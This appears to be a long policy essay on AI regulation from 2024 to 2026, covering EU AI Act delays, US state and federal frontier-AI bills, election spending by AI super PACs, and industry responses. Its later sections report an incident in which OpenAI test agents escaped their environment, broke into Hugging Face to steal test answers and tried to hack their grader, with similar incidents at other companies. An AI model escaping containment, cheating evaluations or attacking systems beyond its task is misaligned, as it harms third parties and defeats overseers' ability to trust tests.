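Commercial demand nearly kept general-purpose models out of the EU AI Act. France originally proposed covering them. The French startup Mistral then raised €105 million, and in late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers should regulate themselves. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The final law kept the duties on developers of these models.

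Pressure then shifted to the AI Act's timetable. In the first half of 2025, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, and that July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration was also lobbying against the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital rules. It had already withdrawn a proposed law on liability for harm done by AI.

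The main argument for putting off the rules was competitiveness. Von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had said in Paris that Europe risked falling behind the United States and China and needed to cut bureaucracy. Kraus cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent. But Europe will not get more data centres by delaying the rules for recruitment software. American companies selling in Europe would have had to follow the same rules, though large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

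The Commission had a better argument because the technical standards were late, and companies would have had to comply before anyone had settled what compliance involved.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring, a delay of sixteen months. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

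The bans stayed in force, as did the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Legislators also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

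The postponement matters less for frontier AI than it first appears, because the parts of the Act that deal with catastrophe kept their timetable. People rejected by faulty hiring or credit systems have lost more than a year of protection.

### Military and defence uses

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators excluded these systems partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and partly because they thought international law was a more suitable framework for weapons.

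The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company builds a system for an army to pick out vehicles in drone video, the Act does not cover it. If a police force later borrows the system to follow cars through a city, the Act covers that use. If the company had sold one product to both from the start, the product would have to meet the Act's requirements for its civilian use, but the army's use would still be exempt.

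Companies that supply European forces may therefore be in much the same position as the Pentagon's suppliers, since the EU AI Act does not cover battlefield use. National law and the laws of war still apply. Military demand is growing. In 2025 NATO planned to bring new technologies into service within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted that moving fast carried "some acquisition and procedural risks".

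### Retreat, or a move into security

Kraus reads all this as a retreat. That fits the summits and the G7 well, because governments that had written about catastrophe in 2023 and 2024 stopped doing so in joint statements. Kraus grants that waiting has advantages. For example, a law that requires one round of tests before release would make little sense if models keep learning afterward. But agreements between governments take years, and there is still no reliable way to verify compliance, so governments that wait for a clear danger may have no time left to negotiate.

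The other reading is that safety work moved into bodies that politicians are less inclined to abolish. Britain's institute is the strongest example. It survived the change in political fashion with its research on loss of control intact, and the government gave it new money when security incidents caused alarm among ministers. It is impossible to know whether it would have received that money under its old name. The old name has done no obvious harm in Australia, whose AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with the British one in May 2026. The White House's softer tone on AI regulation in autumn 2026 also suggests that political attitudes can change again without any institute changing its name.

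The move into security has drawbacks. The British institute dropped its work on bias, and the EU postponed many of its protections against unfair decisions. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of large technology companies, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory signalled a turn towards military uses of AI. The government describes the partnership more narrowly, saying that the laboratory helps to assess the risks of advanced models. Still, a tester that depends on the defence establishment for expertise may find it awkward to question how the armed forces use AI.

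Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. Britain has repeatedly delayed its AI legislation, so its institute sees unreleased models only if developers agree, and a developer that disliked a finding could withdraw access.

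## American AI safety laws and election money, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have given the state a legal way to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, a power Britain's institute lacks. The governor vetoed it. Three states later enacted weaker versions, and by 2026 AI executives and investors were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections, partly over whether states should be allowed to pass such laws.

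### SB 1047

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan that included a testing procedure. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

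The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if committed by a person.

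The fines rose with the size of the model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a developer could have owed up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been

10% × $100 million = $10 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had staunchly resisted the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He wrote that small, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did basic tasks. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's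 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom's objection to regulating models by size had merit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes critics who feared that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine models and miss smaller ones trained more efficiently. The bill let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so a cheap and dangerous model would still have been exempt. But this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. The law Newsom signed a year later also starts at 10^26 operations, which suggests that the threshold was not his decisive objection. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

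### What the later laws kept

Newsom signed that law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Earlier proposals would have required a "kill switch" and outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but neither requirement survived. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Anthropic and a coalition of safety groups and unions supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other business groups said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it.

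New York enacted its RAISE Act in late 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Both take effect at the start of 2027. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
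| Testing | Required, under a published procedure | Left to the company's own framework | Left to the company's own framework | Left to the company's own framework |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, sometimes 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
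| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Similar to the other two |

The biggest loss was the ban on releasing a dangerous model, which none of the three states restored. The fines also shrank. All three laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and for the smallest of these a $1 million fine is

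$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

of a year's revenue. A company that badly wanted to release a model would hardly notice it. The laws rely more on publicity, because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. It can still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but until then a broken promise is also a broken law.

Illinois brought back the annual audit. It also went further than California in protecting employees who report dangers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must run an anonymous reporting system and give employees who use it monthly updates on their response. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

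OpenAI, which had resisted SB 1047, endorsed the three-state approach as the basis for a national standard and called it "reverse federalism". The market-oriented American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. By then, Wiener's original proposal had lost most of the parts that would have cost companies money, which probably explains much of this agreement.

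### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 House Republicans tried to preempt, or federally override, state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In August 2026 KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still listed a challenge to the state laws as a possibility.

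Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to get preemption through Congress by offering federal safety rules in return. The Institute for Law and AI reports that he spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Their June 2026 draft would have required safety frameworks and audits and, for three years, overridden state laws on developing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

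Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Another advocacy group, ARI, ran advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

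In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. It narrowed the preemption to three functions and left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The House did not vote on it that summer. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the floor.

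By December, preemption of state laws had largely dropped out of the leading safety bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious federal proposals and finds that none would override stronger state laws. This was a clear gain for safety advocates, who had been defending those laws for a year and a half, though a future Congress could still reverse it.

### The three federal proposals

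None of the three proposals is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. That last power goes further than anything the states have enacted.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

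The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The act would also let the regulator limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

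SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Maloy said it would leave room for states to set their own safeguards, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Most of the bill's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most measures would apply from July 2028. The bill is still a discussion draft, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January has to start again in the next one.

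### Leading the Future and its opponents

Much of the fight over these laws took place in election campaigns. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and favored light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

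The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how election spending could influence lawmakers. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars supporting friendly candidates in both parties and opposing critics, and took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of such groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A politician who has seen a colleague lose may drop a bill even if no one has spent money in that politician's district.

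A rival network, Public First, launched some months later to support candidates who favoured stronger safeguards. Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the network, according to *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics (Gage, 2026). The company required that its money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked candidates instead of supporting them. Guardrails drew on technology workers and teachers' unions, and a former Harris campaign official helped lead Tomorrow Together. Gage treats them as a separate faction, the "AI populists", who object more to who controls AI than to the technology, but most spending trackers count them on the safety side.

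Some donors started giving because they feared the industry's money. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, says he started after he saw Leading the Future's fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when he thought crypto money had too much influence over candidates' positions.

The two networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, which showed that Leading the Future could help defeat an author of an AI safety law. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

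### Brockman's second donation

Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, in part because of what Curi calls an internal revolt at OpenAI. The withdrawal became public around the start of October. OpenAI had endorsed state safety laws while its president was paying for a campaign to override them, so the staff had reason to ask which position was the company's.

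OpenAI's employees had more success than the Google employees who protested against the Pentagon contract that spring, because they were asking for something easier. Brockman could cancel a political donation without losing a customer or delaying a product. By October the donation was also having less effect, and Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and an aide to Ron Conway, one of its early donors, said Conway regretted giving (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Its later spending included $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

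### How much the groups spent

Published totals for the 2026 elections range from $28 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Crypto and AI super PACs together |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats |
| $72.3 million | Gage | AI super PACs' declared spending for or against candidates, as of 6 November |
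| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $48 million | Curi | Safety groups and individual donors, by mid-October |
| $28.4 million | Hashim and Irwin | Leading the Future and its affiliates, by mid-October |

White puts crypto's share of the $250 million at $170 million, which leaves

$250 million − $170 million = $80 million

for AI. This fits the $79 million, which also comes from White's tracker. Gage's lower total comes from a different tracker, run by the newsletter Transformer, and the two probably disagree about which groups belong to the AI industry. One borderline case is Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that spent about $2 million on three Senate races.

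Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist side. The safety figure is lower than Curi's earlier $48 million because Curi also counted individuals' donations. The industry figure is harder to explain. It is slightly below what Hashim and Irwin had reported for Leading the Future alone three weeks before, though they may have included spending that was not for or against a particular candidate. Either way, the side that wanted stronger rules spent about one and a half times as much as the industry side, which few people would have predicted when Leading the Future launched.

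### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It entered three competitive races and lost all three. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham with $3.2 million according to official filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

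Public First backed candidates in both parties. The Democrats it backed won, including Wiener, who will represent San Francisco in Congress. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

The populist groups claimed a perfect record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the two groups targeted ten candidates in total.

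### Did safety win?

Party explains most of the results without reference to AI, though Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. Both networks did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans in close races, and nine of the populists' ten targets were Republicans. In Florida's 25th District, where the networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer.

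Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, is the only Guardrails target whose defeat the Democratic wave cannot explain. But this was a single race, and he may have lost for local reasons.

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll did not separate the two, and most of the other evidence concerns data centres. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign money, listed data centres first among the public's complaints, then automated jobs, and only then the possibility that AI might "maybe kill us all". Votes against data centres don't show support for model testing, even if the same politicians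 promise both.

Anthropic's $40 million is nearly as much as all the safety and populist super PACs spent on candidates. It did not pay for the super PACs' advertisements, because it could not be used for elections, but a nonprofit whose staff and research are already paid for can ask other donors for campaign money.

In October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft federal bill, which would preempt some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Anthropic called these "sensible policies". Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s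 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already are. Candidates supported by Anthropic's allies may therefore come under pressure to accept weaker laws than most safety groups want.

The industry's clearest loss was its ability to frighten politicians. Lasher and Moran both supported regulation, and Leading the Future had helped one indirectly and the other directly. This loss is better evidence of safety's influence than the number of seats won, because it does not depend on which party did well that year. Incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' control probably contributed more to it than either side's advertising.

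### The industry's account

Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who really cared. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million. It had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, many of whom will sit in the next Congress. Its wins in safe seats are weak evidence that it can change elections, though the winners may still give it a hearing. Fairshake's record is equally weak evidence. Its spokesman boasted of winning 86 of 93 races, but White found that its candidates were clear or likely favourites in 74 of those wins.

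Its supporters' case against state rules is stronger than its election record. They argue that regulation protects established companies from new ones and helps China, and that developers should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Some Democrats share the last concern, including Scott Peters of California, who backed the original FRONTIER Act as an alternative to what he called a "fifty-state patchwork". A catastrophe would also affect people outside Illinois, so it is somewhat odd to leave prevention to whichever states happen to act.

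For the most capable models, however, the patchwork hardly exists yet. Three states have passed nearly the same law, and a company can comply with all three by reporting incidents on the shortest deadline and hiring the auditor Illinois requires. The patchwork argument is stronger against the many other state AI laws, on subjects such as hiring or chatbots for children, where the rules differ more and small companies have to follow them too. The argument also assumes that Congress will set a national standard. If Congress overrides the state laws and then cannot agree on a standard, developers will have no binding safety rules.

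Leading the Future also argues that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition, because a bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. This advice suits a group that spent a year opposing supporters of regulation, but the group is right about the votes. Democrats will need Republican support, and so far Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three proposals.

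## The return of public attention to AI risk in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could attack software, and had turned off the model's usual safeguards. Agents running on the model escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, to steal the answers to the test. This was the best known of the incidents that weakened the AI industry's influence over politicians. Safety work had by then lost ground at the international summits, at the Pentagon and in Anthropic's own policy, so the months that followed show how much of that ground it can regain after an event that draws public attention to AI risk.

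### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agent was its own, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. METR, the outside evaluator, published its investigation on 26 August. By the next day OpenAI had released a fuller report, which Underhill (2026) covered in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

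Researchers already knew that models could turn software flaws into working attacks. In May a university team had published ExploitGym, a benchmark built from 898 real flaws, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exploited 157 of them. A break-in at a named company became national news, which benchmark scores rarely do.

The breach fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, it revealed a possible harm much larger than the actual one, and most policymakers learned of it when the public did. But it had no obvious group of victims beyond one company, since it injured nobody and did little economic damage. Other incidents partly made up for that. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into outside systems, and by 6 August Meta had reported an incident too. DeLeo and colleagues found that a single event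 seldom changes policy unless experience of the problem has built up. In this case, it built up within three weeks through incidents at several companies.

Experts disagreed about what the breach meant. Headlines called the agent "rogue", but Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said the agent had done what it was asked to do, and had cheated. Dario Amodei thought it was worse than that, because the agents had worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Woodward is probably right that no agent rebelled, but that is only partly reassuring, because an agent that cheats this energetically can cause damage without malice. Better security can fix the problem if the main fault was a weak test environment,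 but it will only delay further damage if the fault was in what training had taught the agents to do.

### The employees' statement

A week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and a later version lists 1,171.

The employees asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They reasoned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. The world had no way to gain time if it later needed to. ABC7 Los Angeles'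 *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development, which is a stronger request than the one they signed.

Very senior people signed the statement, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. It was safer to sign than the Google employees' April letter against classified military work, because the signatories weren't asking their employers to do anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further and wrote beside his signature that companies should start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

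### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. Coxon wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

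In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises Coxon's complaint: the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under. Coxon did not call the work fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. News reports of the posts mention no other specific demand.

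Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The estimate is a personal guess that nobody can check. The admission that no plan exists yet is better evidence, because Hubinger runs the research that would have to produce one.

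The day after the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the following weekend. He wrote that he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

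Amodei asked for three things:

1. Every frontier company should give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it needs government support.
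3. Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

He did not ask for a halt to training. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are much more useful to study, so he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. However, slowing down becomes useful just when the models are also worth the most money.

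Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He also objected to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection is stronger against the first step than against the other two, which Amodei admitted would need governments. But only the first step committed Anthropic to anything, and it required the company to let people watch but did not require it to slow down.

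In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. He wanted risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a way to pace frontier development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

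### From "hoax" to the Super Intelligence Force

On 14 September, just after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he hosted the heads of the industry at the White House to sign a safety agreement.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent committee of its board oversight of all three. It should also ensure its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, a clause almost certainly prompted by the summer's incidents.

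Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties, though the signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as largely dealt with. Robles (2026) writes in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

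The accord compares badly with the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. Five of its six signatories promised there to withhold any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds, but neither Basu nor Mascellino mentions such a promise in the accord. The accord does go further on outside checks, which the three American state laws mostly leave out.

Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton leads it, but *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names him and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as joint heads.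 *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the other members.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the break with Anthropic, is also a member, so military demand is represented on the body that will hear about AI accidents. Nobody on the published list comes from an organisation whose main job is AI safety, although the Force plans to consult public interest groups, religious organisations, consumers, companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

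Trump gave the Force two aims, to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. One of its first acts was to tell AI companies to report incidents. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), it had also started a 120-day clock by 16 October, so its first deadline falls in the first half of February 2027. It warned the companies that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord carries no penalty, so it is unclear what the Force could do to a company that ignored the warning.

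According to Reuters, Trump said in early November that "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Over two months he had gone from denying the danger to accepting that somebody should manage it, though his opposition to binding rules had hardly changed.

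### China and the lawsuit

China's government also spoke more openly about the dangers of AI that autumn. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

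The American incidents may have prompted the essay, since they were the obvious recent example of models escaping constraints. But China had signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm in 2023 and may have returned to the subject for its own reasons. An essay in a party journal is not a law, and its most immediate effect may be to weaken the American argument that safety rules would hand China the lead, since China may be writing rules too. In the one practical move between the two governments, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November.

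On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's report *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

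This is a much bigger request than the employees or Amodei made, and a judge might well be reluctant to settle a question of national policy under a consumer protection statute. Even an unsuccessful suit could force companies to hand over internal documents, which would help safety advocates. But a suit could also do some harm, because if candid warnings like Hubinger's can become evidence against an employer, company lawyers will want fewer of them.

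### What changed

Public attention clearly rose, but it is uncertain by how much. The figure of 100 million for Coxon's posts probably includes people who scrolled past them. The November exit poll on AI and data centres cannot show a change because there was no earlier poll to compare it with. The behaviour of politicians is better evidence. The president thought the subject was a hoax, but two weeks later he gathered six companies to sign an accord about it. He would not normally have done so unless he had concluded that voters or the companies themselves were worried.

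In Congress the attention produced more proposals, including the bill that Sanders promised, but no law.

Company practice changed more. OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models and rebuilt its safety procedures. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI started a more restricted pilot the same month. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That may be the most expensive concession of the period, if safety was the main reason for the delay.

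### What did not change

On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors evidently read such warnings and kept their money in. Some may even take them as a sign of how powerful the product will be. Sceptics have long suspected that the industry's talk of danger serves this purpose, a view Coxon was careful to reject.

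AI companies kept releasing models quickly. Google DeepMind released a model on 18 November, its fourth in seven weeks according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's pauses delayed some research for days or weeks but did not persuade its rivals to wait.

Military adoption continued as before. In the month that Coxon resigned, the Pentagon was finishing its move from Anthropic's models to models from competitors, including OpenAI. There is no sign that OpenAI lost any military business because of the breach, although commanders have good reason to care whether a model stays within its instructions.

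So the companies accepted more supervision while they kept building, selling and raising money. Supervision burdens them less than a limit on the speed of development would. An evaluator working at Anthropic takes up staff time and reduces the company's secrecy somewhat, whereas a speed limit would take away part of the growth on which its valuation depends.

### Proposals that were ready beforehand

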